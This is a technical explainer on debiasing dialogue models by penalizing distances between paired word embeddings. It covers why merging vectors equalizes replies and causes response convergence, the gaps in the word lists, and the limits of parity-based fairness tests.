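# Word embedding regularization for debiasing neural models, and the trade-off between fairness and response diversity

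## Background: word vectors, dialogue models and learned bias

Word embedding regularization is a method for reducing social bias in neural models that produce text. These models represent each word as a list of numbers called its embedding. The method adds an embedding penalty to the loss that training minimizes. The designer chooses counterpart pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "husband" and "wife", that the model should treat as equivalents for two groups. The penalty grows with the distance between the two embeddings in each pair, so training pulls them toward each other.

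Liu, Dacon and colleagues proposed word embedding regularization for dialogue systems, programs that reply to a user's messages, in *Does Gender Matter?* (2019). In their test, the method closed every measured gap between replies to messages about men and about women. The model also gave nearly the same replies to both kinds of message, and Liu and colleagues warned of a possible trade-off between fairness and performance. Whether a designer can close the gaps without making the replies nearly the same depends on how such models store and use words.

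### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents a word as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a usual range of 50 to 1,000 dimensions, none of which has a clear meaning by itself. The relative positions of words are meaningful because words that occur in similar contexts are close together, so "honey" and "candy" lie near "sweet".

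Word2vec, a widely used algorithm for learning embeddings, starts with random vectors and works through a large body of text. For a word with vector w and a possible neighbour with vector c, it computes the dot product w·c (multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results) and uses it to calculate the probability, 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)), that the two words occur near each other. If they occur together, the algorithm moves their vectors closer. It also picks some random words that do not occur there and moves their vectors away from w.

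A case in two dimensions shows one such step. Let "nurse" start at (1, 0), "she" at (0, 1) and "he" at (0, −1). Both pronouns have a dot product of 0 with "nurse", and so a probability of 0.5. Now the text contains "nurse" next to "she". The rule adds to each of the two vectors a fraction of the other, equal to the step size times the error in the probability. With a step size of 0.5 the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which takes "nurse" to (1, 0.25) and "she" to (0.25, 1). The probability of "she" near "nurse" rises to 0.62. The vector for "he" has not moved at all, yet its probability near "nurse" has dropped to 0.44, because "nurse" has moved away from it. (Word2vec actually keeps two vectors for each word, one as target and one as neighbour. The example uses one of each.)

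Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, as does GloVe, a similar algorithm that uses counts of how often words occur together. Current large language models also start with a fixed vector for each word, but their later layers compute a new vector for the word in each context.

### From a message to a reply

The dialogue model that Liu and colleagues modified is a sequence-to-sequence model. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, developed the design for translation, and Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied it to conversation. It has two parts. The encoder takes in the embeddings of the message one word at a time and updates an internal state at each step. Its last state is a vector v of fixed length, which Vinyals and Le describe as a "thought vector". The decoder starts from v, assigns a probability to every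 word in the vocabulary, outputs one, takes that word as its next input, and continues until it outputs an end marker. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, y₃ … is therefore a product:

p(reply | message) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × p(y₃ | v, y₁, y₂) × …

Liu and colleagues used three-layer recurrent networks for both parts, started from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, and trained the model on about 2.5 million single exchanges from Twitter.

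In this design, the decoder receives the message only through the state v, so v must carry any group information the decoder uses, meaning anything that reveals which group the message is about. Vinyals and Le trained a model on film subtitles and asked it for opinions of famous people. It referred to Cleopatra as "she" and Bill Gates as "he", which a model could not do reliably if its state contained no information about gender.

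Training adjusts the model's parameters, including its embeddings, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the real replies. The usual loss here is cross-entropy, which adds −log p for each word of the real reply, where p is the probability the model gave that word. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.3. After each batch of examples, gradient descent shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the total.

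A regularization term is an extra quantity that the designer adds to this loss to favour some property besides accurate prediction:

total loss = original loss + k × penalty

When the penalty's weight k is 0, the penalty has no effect. As k grows, training gives up more predictive accuracy to reduce the penalty. In word embedding regularization, the penalty is the sum of the distances between the two vectors in each counterpart pair.

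A trained model outputs probabilities for the next word, and a procedure called decoding uses them to produce text. Suppose that after "she is" the model gives "sweet" a probability of 0.5, "funny" 0.3 and "evil" 0.2. Greedy search always takes the most probable word, "sweet". Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial replies at each step and outputs the reply with the highest overall probability among those it has kept. Both methods are deterministic, so the same internal state always leads to the same reply. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "evil" one time in five on average. Common variants discard unlikely words before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable words, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold.

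The choice of decoding procedure affects measured bias as well as style. In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared decoding procedures on GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet. Beam search produced the least varied text and scored best on the three bias metrics for which zero means no bias. None of the metrics accounted for variety, which Sheng and colleagues name as a possible confounder, so some of the apparent fairness may have come from the text being more uniform.

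### How a model picks up bias

The loss does not distinguish useful regularities from stereotypes. If people on Twitter write differently about women than about men, a model that reproduces the difference predicts their replies better. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, found that bias grew as the loss fell during training. One of their measures was how much the probability of an occupation changed when a sentence began with "She is a" instead of "He is a".

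Liu and colleagues illustrate the result in dialogue with two messages that differ in one word. To "Hahaha, he has a really cute laugh and smile", the system replied that he "really is the sweetest". When "she" replaced "he", it replied "She cute but she is also kinda evil." Messages like these, identical except that words for one group are swapped with their counterparts for another, are called parallel contexts. Both replies came from a retrieval model, which selects an existing sentence rather than composing one. Its 500,000 candidate sentences came from the training conversations, so any unkind reply it gave was originally written by a person on Twitter. Over 300,000 pairs, the retrieval model and the sequence-to-sequence model both showed the same bias.

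### Correcting the vectors

Research on bias in word embeddings is older than research on bias in dialogue models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec vectors learned from Google News articles. The difference between two word vectors often represents a relation between the words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but it is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

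Bolukbasi and colleagues located gender in the space by taking the differences within ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "daughter" and "son". They computed the direction g along which these differences varied most, and it explained most of the variance. They then corrected the finished vectors in two steps, neutralizing and equalizing. Neutralizing removes the component along g from each gender-neutral word, so that w becomes w − (w·g)g, rescaled to length 1. Equalizing sets the two words of a gendered pair at mirror-image positions on either side of the neutral words.

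In the two-dimensional example, g is (0, 1), and neutralizing returns "nurse" from (1, 0.25) to (1, 0). That alone is not enough, because "she" has moved too and still has a larger dot product with "nurse" than "he" has. Equalizing puts the pronouns at about (0.12, 0.99) and (0.12, −0.99), equally close to "nurse".

Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept the pronouns far apart. They centred each word pair before rescaling it because "male" and "female" both happened to lie on the female side of the gender direction g. Without centring, these two words would have ended up with identical vectors, and the analogy "father is to male as mother is to female" would have disappeared. The embedding penalty pushes pairs toward the outcome they were trying to avoid. Even their milder equalizing step discards a useful distinction, as they point out, since one can "grandfather" a regulation but not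 "grandmother" it. They also offered a softer version with an adjustable trade-off.

Other researchers built the correction into the learning of the vectors. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that the earlier method needs a classifier to decide which words are neutral, and that it strips out gender information of use in fields such as medicine. Their variant of GloVe, GN-GloVe, reserves one dimension of each vector for gender and minimizes

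J = J_G + λ_d·J_D + λ_e·J_E

Here J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. J_D pushes words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition in the reserved dimension, and J_E pushes the remaining dimensions of neutral words to be perpendicular to the gender direction. The two λ's are weights, like k above. A user who wants no gender information can drop the reserved dimension.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods, and each did better on one test. The first test was coreference resolution, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, accuracy was 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. GN-GloVe cut the gap to 20.5 points, or 16.1 without the reserved dimension, and the after-training correction cut it to 15.7. The second test measured how well the vectors kept the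 gender information that belongs to a word's definition. The task was to choose which of four word pairs matches "he" and "she". GN-GloVe vectors led to a pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% for the corrected vectors.

### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Word vectors are harder to debias when they are part of a larger model. Lu and colleagues applied the Bolukbasi correction to a coreference model that keeps adjusting its embeddings during training. When they corrected the vectors before training, occupational bias fell by only 15%, and they concluded that the model had relearned what they removed. When they corrected them after training, bias fell by 69% but accuracy dropped by three points. In a recurrent language model, correcting the vectors after training raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing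 among, from 83 to 1,128, because the later layers had adapted to the old vectors. A correction applied throughout training should reduce both problems, since it keeps opposing the relearning while the other layers adjust to the changing vectors.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) classifies remedies by the stage at which they intervene. A designer can change the data, change the training, or change only the trained model's outputs, either by steering the decoding or by rewriting the finished text. The embedding penalty changes the training. Sheng and colleagues list it with other regularization methods, and they say the main drawback of this group is the cost of retraining a model for each newly discovered bias.

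The main method that changes the data is counterpart data augmentation (CDA), which Lu and colleagues introduced as "counterfactual" data augmentation. It adds a copy of each example to the training set, with every group word replaced by its counterpart. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), from which Liu and colleagues took the idea, CDA adds "the man cleaned the kitchen" to a training set that contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen".

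Swapping takes care because "her" has to become "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, and "Queen Elizabeth" should not become "King Elizabeth". Blind swapping also produces nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause, and notes that the larger dataset lengthens training. Some variants train only on the swapped copies, and others swap words at random without adding copies. Work on the method continues, for example in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026). In the recurrent language model of Lu and colleagues, the simplest version cut occupational bias by 85% and left perplexity almost unchanged.

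Liu and colleagues swapped gendered words in both the message and the reply, which enlarged their training set from about 2.58 to 4.20 million exchanges. If one exchange answered a message about a woman's laugh by calling her evil, the enlarged set would also contain the same exchange about a man. This balances the replies across genders, but "he" in the message still goes with "he" in the reply, so training encourages the model to distinguish "he" from "she".

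The embedding penalty was proposed as the alternative for cases where the learning algorithm may not access the training data. This reason is weak as stated, because a model cannot minimize the combined loss without training data. The penalty does avoid rewriting and enlarging the dataset. It still needs a list of counterpart pairs, and it acts directly on the vectors of those words, shrinking the difference between "he" and "she" before the encoder processes the rest of the message.

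## How the penalty on paired words works

### The loss and one training step

Liu and colleagues train the dialogue model to minimize

L_reg = L_ori + k × Σ ‖e_w − e_w′‖

L_ori is the cross-entropy loss on the real replies. The sum runs over all counterpart pairs (w, w′), e_w is the embedding of w, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They set the penalty weight k to 0.5.

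At each training step, the software works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The penalty adds its own gradient to the vectors of the listed words. Write d for the difference e_w − e_w′. The gradient of ‖d‖ with respect to e_w is d/‖d‖, an arrow of length 1 that points from w′ toward w. For e_w′ it is the same arrow reversed. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η, so the two updates are

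e_w ← e_w − η × (gradient of L_ori for w + k·d/‖d‖)

e_w′ ← e_w′ − η × (gradient of L_ori for w′ − k·d/‖d‖)

If "she" is at (0, 1) and "he" is at (0, −1), with η = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the penalty moves each pronoun 0.05 toward the other. If the replies in the batch are easier to predict when the pronouns are farther apart, and the ordinary loss therefore moves each one 0.03 outward, the combined step takes "she" to (0, 0.98) and "he" to (0, −0.98), reducing their distance from 2 to 1.96.

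The penalty acts on every pair at every step, but the ordinary loss moves a word's input vector only when the word occurs in the batch. The ordinary loss therefore does almost nothing to counteract the penalty on a rare pair such as "usher" and "usherette". "He" and "she" occur constantly, and telling them apart helps the model predict replies, so they should be among the last pairs to merge as k increases.

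### Why the distance is not squared

The vector d/‖d‖ has length 1 however close the two word vectors are, so the penalty's gradient keeps magnitude k until they meet, and the penalty can merge them. Squaring the distance would give a gradient of 2k·d, which shrinks as the vectors approach each other, so they would get closer without merging.

When two equal vectors move a small distance r apart, the ordinary loss falls by about F × r, where F is the length of its gradient with respect to d at d = 0. The unsquared penalty rises by k × r. If k is larger than F, the total loss rises whichever way the vectors move, so d = 0 is a minimum. The squared penalty rises by only k × r², which is less than F × r when r is small enough, so a small separation always lowers the total loss, however large k is.

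For example, suppose the ordinary loss, as a function of d, is (a/2)‖d − d₀‖², where d₀ is the difference that is best for prediction, a = 0.1 and ‖d₀‖ = 4. The force at d = 0 is then a‖d₀‖ = 0.4. With the unsquared penalty, the total loss is lowest at a distance of ‖d₀‖ − k/a, or at 0 if that is negative. With the squared penalty, it is lowest at a‖d₀‖/(a + 2k).

| Penalty weight k | Distance left, unsquared penalty | Distance left, squared penalty |
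|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 |

At k = 0.25, the squared penalty brings the vectors closer together than the unsquared one because it pulls harder at any distance above one half. But the squared penalty never reduces the distance to zero, while the unsquared penalty does once k reaches 0.4, and increasing k further changes nothing.

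Statisticians know this behaviour from other problems. In *Network Lasso*, Hallac, Leskovec and Boyd (2015) studied a penalty of exactly this form on the links of a network. In their main example, each house has its own price model, and the penalty applies to the difference between the models of neighbouring houses. They stress that the penalty uses the norm rather than its square because this makes linked vectors equal, not just similar. They also show that, if a common solution exists, all the vectors become equal once the penalty's weight exceeds some finite value. *Biconvex Clustering* (2020) squares the norms in a related penalty to make the computation easier, and in that method each data point keeps its own centre.

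Hallac and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not. For a dialogue model, the argument above shows only that the merged state is a local minimum, one that small changes to the vectors cannot improve on. The force F also depends on the rest of the network. If the distance between "he" and "she" shrinks tenfold while the encoder becomes ten times more sensitive in that direction, the model predicts as well as before, but the penalty for that pair falls to a tenth. Two vectors that are close but not equal may therefore carry as much group information as two distant ones, while equal vectors give later layers no way to distinguish the two words.

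The effect of a given k depends on whether the program averages or sums the cross-entropy over the words in a batch. Summing makes the force F hundreds or thousands of times larger, so the same k could merge every pair in a program that averages and hardly any in one that sums.

### How close training gets to zero

Because training takes steps of finite size, a constant pull makes the vectors overshoot. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, analysed the simplest case, in which gradient descent minimizes only a penalty on the absolute value of each parameter. With a constant learning rate, the parameters almost never land on zero and end up jumping back and forth across it by a distance equal to the learning rate times the penalty weight. From a start at 0.5053, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight of 1, a parameter settles into alternating between 0.0053 and −0.0047. With a weight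 of 100 it alternates between 0.5053 and −0.4947, so the stronger penalty leaves it much farther from zero. Kumar saw the same effect in an image-recognition network, where more than 90% of the parameters ended within 0.00001 of zero with a penalty weight of 0.002, but fewer than 0.2% did with a weight of 2.

The distance between two paired vectors behaves the same way, except that both vectors move, so the gap changes by 2ηk per step. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0. With k = 0.5, the gap would change by 1 at every step, which is large compared with the distances in the table. But they also clipped the gradient at 0.1. According to ParlAI's *Seq2Seq Agent*, the documentation for the type of model they trained, clipping limits the length of the whole gradient. Their list has about 125 gender pairs, or 250 vectors, each with a penalty gradient of length 0.5. The combined gradient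 has length 0.5 × √250, or about 7.9, so clipping it to 0.1 divides it by 79. Each vector then moves about 0.006 per step, and each gap closes by about 0.013. A pair that starts 4 apart needs roughly 320 steps to meet, and afterwards the gap jumps within a range of about 0.013. By default, ParlAI also halves the learning rate when progress stalls, which narrows the range further.

This estimate leaves out the ordinary gradient and assumes that the program clipped the gradients of both parts of the loss together. If it did, clipping also divided the ordinary gradient by about 79. This continued even when the distances between paired words were jumping around zero, because the gradient of an unsquared penalty doesn't shrink as the words get closer. The penalty could then slow the rest of the model's learning and make replies duller, apart from any effect of merging the paired words. Liu and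 colleagues did not test for this.

Even if the embeddings of "he" and "she" became identical, they would not stay that way. At d = 0, the unit vector d/‖d‖ is undefined. PyTorch, the library ParlAI runs on, uses the shortest valid subgradient at such points, which here is zero. The penalty therefore has no effect for one step. The next batch moves the two words slightly differently, and the penalty starts pulling them together again.

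A designer who wants exactly equal vectors can replace the plain gradient step with a proximal step, which jumps to the best nearby point rather than following the slope past it. *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) uses a proximal step for a penalty meant to set parameters to zero. For a counterpart pair, the proximal step moves both vectors toward their midpoint and stops there if they would otherwise cross. The algorithm of Hallac and colleagues includes this rule, replacing each vector with a weighted average of the two. When the weights reach one half each, both vectors become the midpoint.

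### Equal vectors give equal replies

Let M and M′ be parallel contexts, and suppose that e_w = e_w′ for every pair of words in which they differ.

1. The encoder receives the same vectors in the same order from both messages, so it ends in the same state: v(M) = v(M′).
2. The decoder's probabilities depend only on v and on the words it has already output, so p(reply | M) = p(reply | M′) for every possible reply.

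Under deterministic decoding, these probabilities determine the reply, so the two replies are identical. Under sampling, the two replies have the same distribution but can still differ. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "sweet", "funny" and "evil", two separate draws match only 38% of the time, but the differences are unrelated to gender.

The proof doesn't depend on the model being a recurrent network, so it also holds for a transformer, or for a retrieval model that selects its reply by comparing the encoded message with stored candidates. If the distributions of replies are the same for both groups, the parity gap (the difference between the two groups' averages) is zero, apart from chance variation under sampling. This is true for any measurement of the replies, such as offensiveness, sentiment or length, including measurements the designer never considered.

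For the same reason, the model loses every difference that a user would want it to keep. Liu and colleagues' list includes "bride" and "groom". A model that has merged them must give the same advice on what each should wear, unless another word in the message shows which one is meant. Complete merging therefore directly causes response convergence, in which replies to parallel contexts become the same, even with a good dataset and a strong model.

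Nearly equal vectors give nearly the same result, because the encoder's state differs only slightly between the two messages and greedy search changes its output only where two candidate words were almost tied. In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), some of the same researchers trained models with the penalty at k = 0.25 and ran 30,000 message pairs through each. The model trained on Twitter gave offensive replies to 24.147% of the messages about men and 24.140% of those about women, a difference of two replies. For a model trained on Reddit discussions of films, the two figures were equal. If the replies had been sampled independently, the counts would typically have differed by about a hundred, so the decoding was almost certainly deterministic, which is also ParlAI's default. The difference of two replies in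 the Twitter model suggests that some vectors were not quite equal.

### Input vectors and output vectors

A sequence-to-sequence model may store a word's vector in more than one table. The encoder has a table for the words in the message, the decoder has one for the words already produced, and the output layer has one for scoring candidates for the next word. In ParlAI the three tables are separate by default, but a designer can share two or all of them. Liu and colleagues' formula does not specify which table e_w comes from. The proof requires only the encoder's table, but merging vectors in the others has further effects.

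The output layer scores a word w by taking the dot product of its output vector u_w with the decoder's current state h, often adding a fixed number b_w for how common the word is. The probability of the word is proportional to e raised to that score, so the ratio between the two pronouns is

p(he) / p(she) = e^((u_he − u_she)·h + b_he − b_she)

If u_he = u_she, the ratio does not depend on the state h, so it is the same in every context, and it is exactly 1 if there is no b term. The model therefore cannot use the context "my mother said that" to favour "she" over "he". Under greedy search it always outputs the same one of the two, and under sampling it chooses between them at random in fixed proportions.

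The decoder's input embeddings affect whether pronouns stay consistent within a reply. After the decoder outputs a pronoun, it takes that pronoun's vector as its next input. If "he" and "she" have the same input vector, the rest of the reply cannot depend on which one the decoder output, so a sampled reply may begin with "she" and continue with "himself".

If training merges only the encoder's vectors, the decoder can still use both pronouns correctly within a sentence. But it gets no information from the message about which one to use unless some other word supplies it, so it will tend to output whichever fits the training replies better on average. An example from Liu, Wang and colleagues seems to fit this pattern. Their model received two messages about a sick child, one about a "poor boy" and one about a "poor girl", and replied to both with "I don't think she is", followed by nearly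 the same words again. This suggests that the output vectors had stayed distinct but doesn't prove it, because a model that scores the two pronouns equally in every context would also keep producing the same one.

Many current language models use a single embedding table for input and output, so a penalty on the input vectors also removes the model's ability to choose between the paired words when it generates text.

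### What a word list leaves out

The penalty acts only on the words in its list. The gender list of Liu and colleagues leaves out "guy", "gentlemen", "him", "himself" and "herself". It pairs "her" with "his", so it treats "her" only as a possessive. After merging, the encoder receives "I miss her" as if it were "I miss his", while "him" keeps its own vector. The model can therefore still treat "I miss her" and "I miss him" differently.

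The list of pairs contains no names, so a message about Jessica's laugh still differs from one about James's laugh, and the model can attach to the names whatever it learned about women and men. Names are harder to add than pronouns because "Jessica" has no natural counterpart, and pairing it with an arbitrary male name would make two particular people indistinguishable. Other words, such as "pregnant" or "beard", carry group information without naming a group, and merging them with any other word would destroy their meaning.

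Liu and colleagues built their test messages from the same word list that defines the penalty, so parallel messages in the gender test differ only in words whose embeddings the penalty pulls together. A model that has fully merged the embeddings of each pair therefore passes the test, regardless of how it treats words outside the list, such as "him" or "Jessica".

Some pairs are also not really counterparts. The list pairs "manager" with "manageress", though most people call a woman in that job a manager. It pairs "governor" with "matron", and "god" with "goddess", so "oh my god" counts as a message about men. For these pairs, the penalty removes differences in meaning that have little to do with gender.

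The list for race, which pairs standard English expressions with African American ones, is more troublesome because several words appear in more than one pair. "Cool" is paired with "lit", "sick" and "ill". If all three pairs merge, the four words share one vector, and the model cannot distinguish "my grandmother is ill" from "my grandmother is cool". Hallac and colleagues describe the same effect in networks, where linked vectors collapse into clusters with a common value. The ordinary loss should strongly discourage this merger, since people reply very differently to the two messages, and a moderate k may not be enough to cause it.

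Many entries in the race list are phrases. The list pairs "turn off" with "dub" and "very good" with "supafly", but e_w is defined for single words, and Liu and colleagues give no rule for phrases. Even if a designer averaged the vectors of "turn" and "off" and pulled the average toward "dub", the proof would not apply, because the encoder would still receive two vectors for "turn off" and one for "dub". This may be why the model with the penalty still had very small gaps between the race groups, although its gender gaps were exactly zero.

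Words missing from the model's vocabulary cause a similar problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 words, which probably does not include "millionairess", "manageress" or "murderess". Recurrent models of this kind usually give all unknown words one shared vector. A program that looked up the word pairs without checking for unknown words would pull "millionaire", "manager" and "murderer" toward that shared vector, and so toward one another.

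Current language models avoid unknown words by splitting rare words into several tokens, each with its own vector. "Waiter" might be one token and "waitress" two. As with phrases, the two messages then have different lengths, so merging individual vectors cannot make the messages equal. Penalizing the tokens separately has side effects, because a token that ends "waitress" may also end "mattress". Even short words need several entries, since "she", "She" and "she" with a space before it are often three different tokens.

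### Training without altering the data

Liu (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Natural Languages*, again recommends the penalty for cases in which the training data are out of reach, although L_ori cannot be computed without them. A narrower version of this argument holds, because the penalty depends only on the vocabulary and the list of pairs. An engineer can write it without seeing any conversations, and the owner of a private dataset can then run the training. With CDA, someone has to write rules that swap words inside sentences, and those rules are difficult to check without reading the results. For 125 pairs of 300-dimensional vectors, the penalty also adds only some tens of thousands of simple operations to a step, which is negligible next to the computation needed to run the network. A designer who uses CDA could avoid storing the enlarged dataset by swapping words as each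 batch loads, but the program would still have to read and change the text.

Someone who has a finished model but no data can merge the vectors directly by replacing both members of each pair with their average. The proof then applies exactly, because the difference between the paired vectors is zero, whereas training may only bring it close to zero. However, predictions can become much worse because the later layers have not adapted to the new vectors. Lu and colleagues encountered this problem when they corrected a finished language model.

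If the data is available, a designer can merge the vectors for "he" and "she" completely without a penalty by giving both words the same entry in the encoder's table from the start. Training then adapts all the other parameters to the shared vector. The designer has no weight to tune, and the difference between the vectors cannot jump around zero. Unlike a shared entry, a penalty with k below the merging point moves the vectors closer but leaves them distinct. In that range, the proof no longer guarantees equal treatment, and the replies to parallel contexts can still differ.

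## What counts as fair treatment of two groups

A model can reply differently to messages about two groups without treating either group worse. It might answer a message about a man's promotion with "Good for him!" and the same message about a woman with "She earned it!" Liu and colleagues define fairness by a measured property of the replies, so a fair model can still word its replies differently for each group.

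### Equal averages over parallel contexts

Let D be the dialogue model, which turns a message C into a reply D(C). Let M be a measurement that turns a reply into a number, such as 1 for an offensive reply and 0 for any other. According to Liu and colleagues, the model is fair to groups A and B on the measurement M if

E[M(D(C_A))] = E[M(D(C_B))]

The left side is the average over messages that mention group A, the right side is the average over their parallel contexts, and the parity gap is the difference between the two. Since parallel contexts differ only in the group words, any gap beyond chance must come from those words. Real messages about men and women also differ in topic, so comparing them unaltered would mix the effect of topic with the effect of the group words.

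Fairness in this sense always refers to one measurement, so a model can be fair on offensiveness but not on sentiment. Liu and colleagues chose this approach over two older ones, counting the gender words in a text and collecting human ratings. They argue that word counts confuse bias with reasonable differences between genders, and that human ratings are subjective and hard to collect at scale.

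They used automatic measurements instead. A classifier built for dialogue labeled each reply as offensive or not. A sentiment tool called VADER rated each reply from −1 to 1. They counted only scores above 0.8 as positive and below −0.8 as negative, because such ratings are unreliable for short texts. For gender, they also counted career words ("engineer", "office") and family words ("wedding", "parent"). For race, they counted pleasant words ("lovely") and unpleasant words ("awful").

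The test messages came from a second Twitter dataset of about 2.4 million exchanges. Liu and colleagues selected messages that contained a word from their lists and swapped the listed words, which gave 300,000 pairs of parallel contexts for gender and as many for race. For each measurement they computed

Z = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(S_A²/n + S_B²/n)

where x̄_A and x̄_B are the two averages, S_A² and S_B² are the variances, and n is 300,000. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. If the true gap is zero, Z lies outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. When it does (a p-value below 0.05), they consider the model unfair on that measurement.

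For example, the sequence-to-sequence model gave offensive replies to 36.763% of the messages about men and 40.098% of those about women. The variances are 0.36763 × 0.63237 = 0.2325 and 0.40098 × 0.59902 = 0.2402. The standard error is √(0.4727/300,000) = 0.001255, and Z is −0.03335/0.001255, or about −26.6, which is so far from zero that it would almost never occur by chance.

### The gaps before debiasing

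Liu and colleagues tested both the sequence-to-sequence model and the retrieval model. The results for gender were:

| Measurement | Sequence-to-sequence, men | Sequence-to-sequence, women | Retrieval, men | Retrieval, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.76% | 40.10% | 21.08% | 23.76% |
| Positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | 11.68% | 10.88% |
| Negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | 1.86% | 1.96% |
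| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 137.8 | 146.6 |

For race, they compared messages in standard English with versions containing African American English expressions:

| Measurement | Sequence-to-sequence, standard | Sequence-to-sequence, African American | Retrieval, standard | Retrieval, African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
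| Offensive replies | 26.08% | 27.10% | 12.41% | 16.41% |
| Positive replies | 2.51% | 2.06% | 10.70% | 9.67% |
| Negative replies | 0.39% | 0.47% | 1.38% | 1.54% |
| Pleasant words per 1,000 replies | 122.6 | 104.3 | 284.3 | 233.8 |
| Unpleasant words per 1,000 replies | 80.8 | 134.0 | 123.1 | 171.0 |

All twenty gaps put women or African American English at a disadvantage, or fit the stereotype that associates men with careers and women with family. Nineteen of them are statistically significant. In both models, replies about men and replies to standard English also used more varied words (higher lexical diversity). Liu and colleagues report no significance test for diversity, because it is measured across a whole set of replies and their definition of fairness needs a score for each reply.

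The apparent size of a gap depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to one group's rate. Liu and colleagues give each gap as a percentage of the first group's value, so the difference of 0.44 percentage points in negative replies about men and women becomes 60.9%. The choice of measure can change which model looks more biased. The gender gap in offensive replies is larger in the sequence-to-sequence model when measured in percentage points (3.3 against 2.7), but larger in the retrieval model when measured relative to the rate for men (12.7% against 9.1%).

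### What the significance test can show

Only the gap in the sequence-to-sequence model's career words was not significant (p = 0.21). This does not show that the model used them equally often for men and women. The gap is 0.4 words per 1,000 replies, with a standard error of about 0.3, so the data fit anything from 0.2 more words for women to 1.0 more for men, which is almost a third of the average. The retrieval model's relative gap is nearly the same size (11.6%, against 11.8% for the sequence-to-sequence model) but highly significant, because career words are more common in its replies and the estimate is more precise.

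With 300,000 pairs, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant. The sequence-to-sequence model gave positive replies to 2.62% of messages about men and 2.53% of messages about women, a difference with a p-value of 0.028. To support a claim of equality, a researcher would first have to decide how large a gap is tolerable, for instance half a percentage point of offensive replies, and then show that the whole range of plausible gaps lies within that limit. The samples are large enough for this, since the margin of error for offensive replies is about a quarter of a percentage point.

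The formula also treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, although each reply in one set is paired with a reply in the other. Suppose about 40% of all replies are offensive, and the two replies in a pair are nearly always both offensive or both inoffensive. In 3,000 pairs only the reply about the woman is offensive, and in 2,700 only the reply about the man. Liu and colleagues' formula gives a Z of about 0.8, so the model passes. A paired test uses only the 5,700 pairs in which the replies differ and gives 300/√5,700, or about 4, which is clear evidence of bias. The unpaired test is therefore least sensitive when the replies to parallel contexts are very similar, as they are in a model trained with the embedding penalty.

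Averaging over all messages can also hide bias. A model that is rude about women in messages about sport and equally rude about men in messages about childcare can show no overall gap between the two groups. Common words such as "he" and "she" also count for far more in the average than rarer ones such as "waiter" and "waitress". *StereoSet*, a widely used test of stereotypes in language models, has a similar weakness. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a model that improves on the most heavily sampled topics can look fairer overall while remaining biased on religion or gender.

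### Equally bad and equally absurd replies

More than a third of the sequence-to-sequence model's replies in the gender test were offensive, whichever gender the message mentioned. Raising the rate for men to 40% would close the gap and make the model fair on this measurement, but men would be worse off and women no better off. A model with offensive rates of 1% for men and 2% for women would be unfair, with a Z of about −32, farther from zero than the real model's −26.6. Parity measures only the difference between groups, so it has to be combined with a limit on how bad the replies may be for anyone.

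Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, raise the same problem about tests that check whether a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. They argue that some statements are so demeaning that a model should give them a low probability for every group, and that ranking two sentences cannot show whether it does. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by publishing each group's rate as well as the gap, so readers can see that both rates are high.

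A reply can also be inoffensive and still make no sense. Liu, Wang and colleagues warn in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* that a model pushed toward giving both genders the same reply may produce sentences like "he gave birth to a baby". Such a sentence would not count against a model on any of the measurements above, and a model that answers every message with "I don't know" is perfectly fair on all of them.

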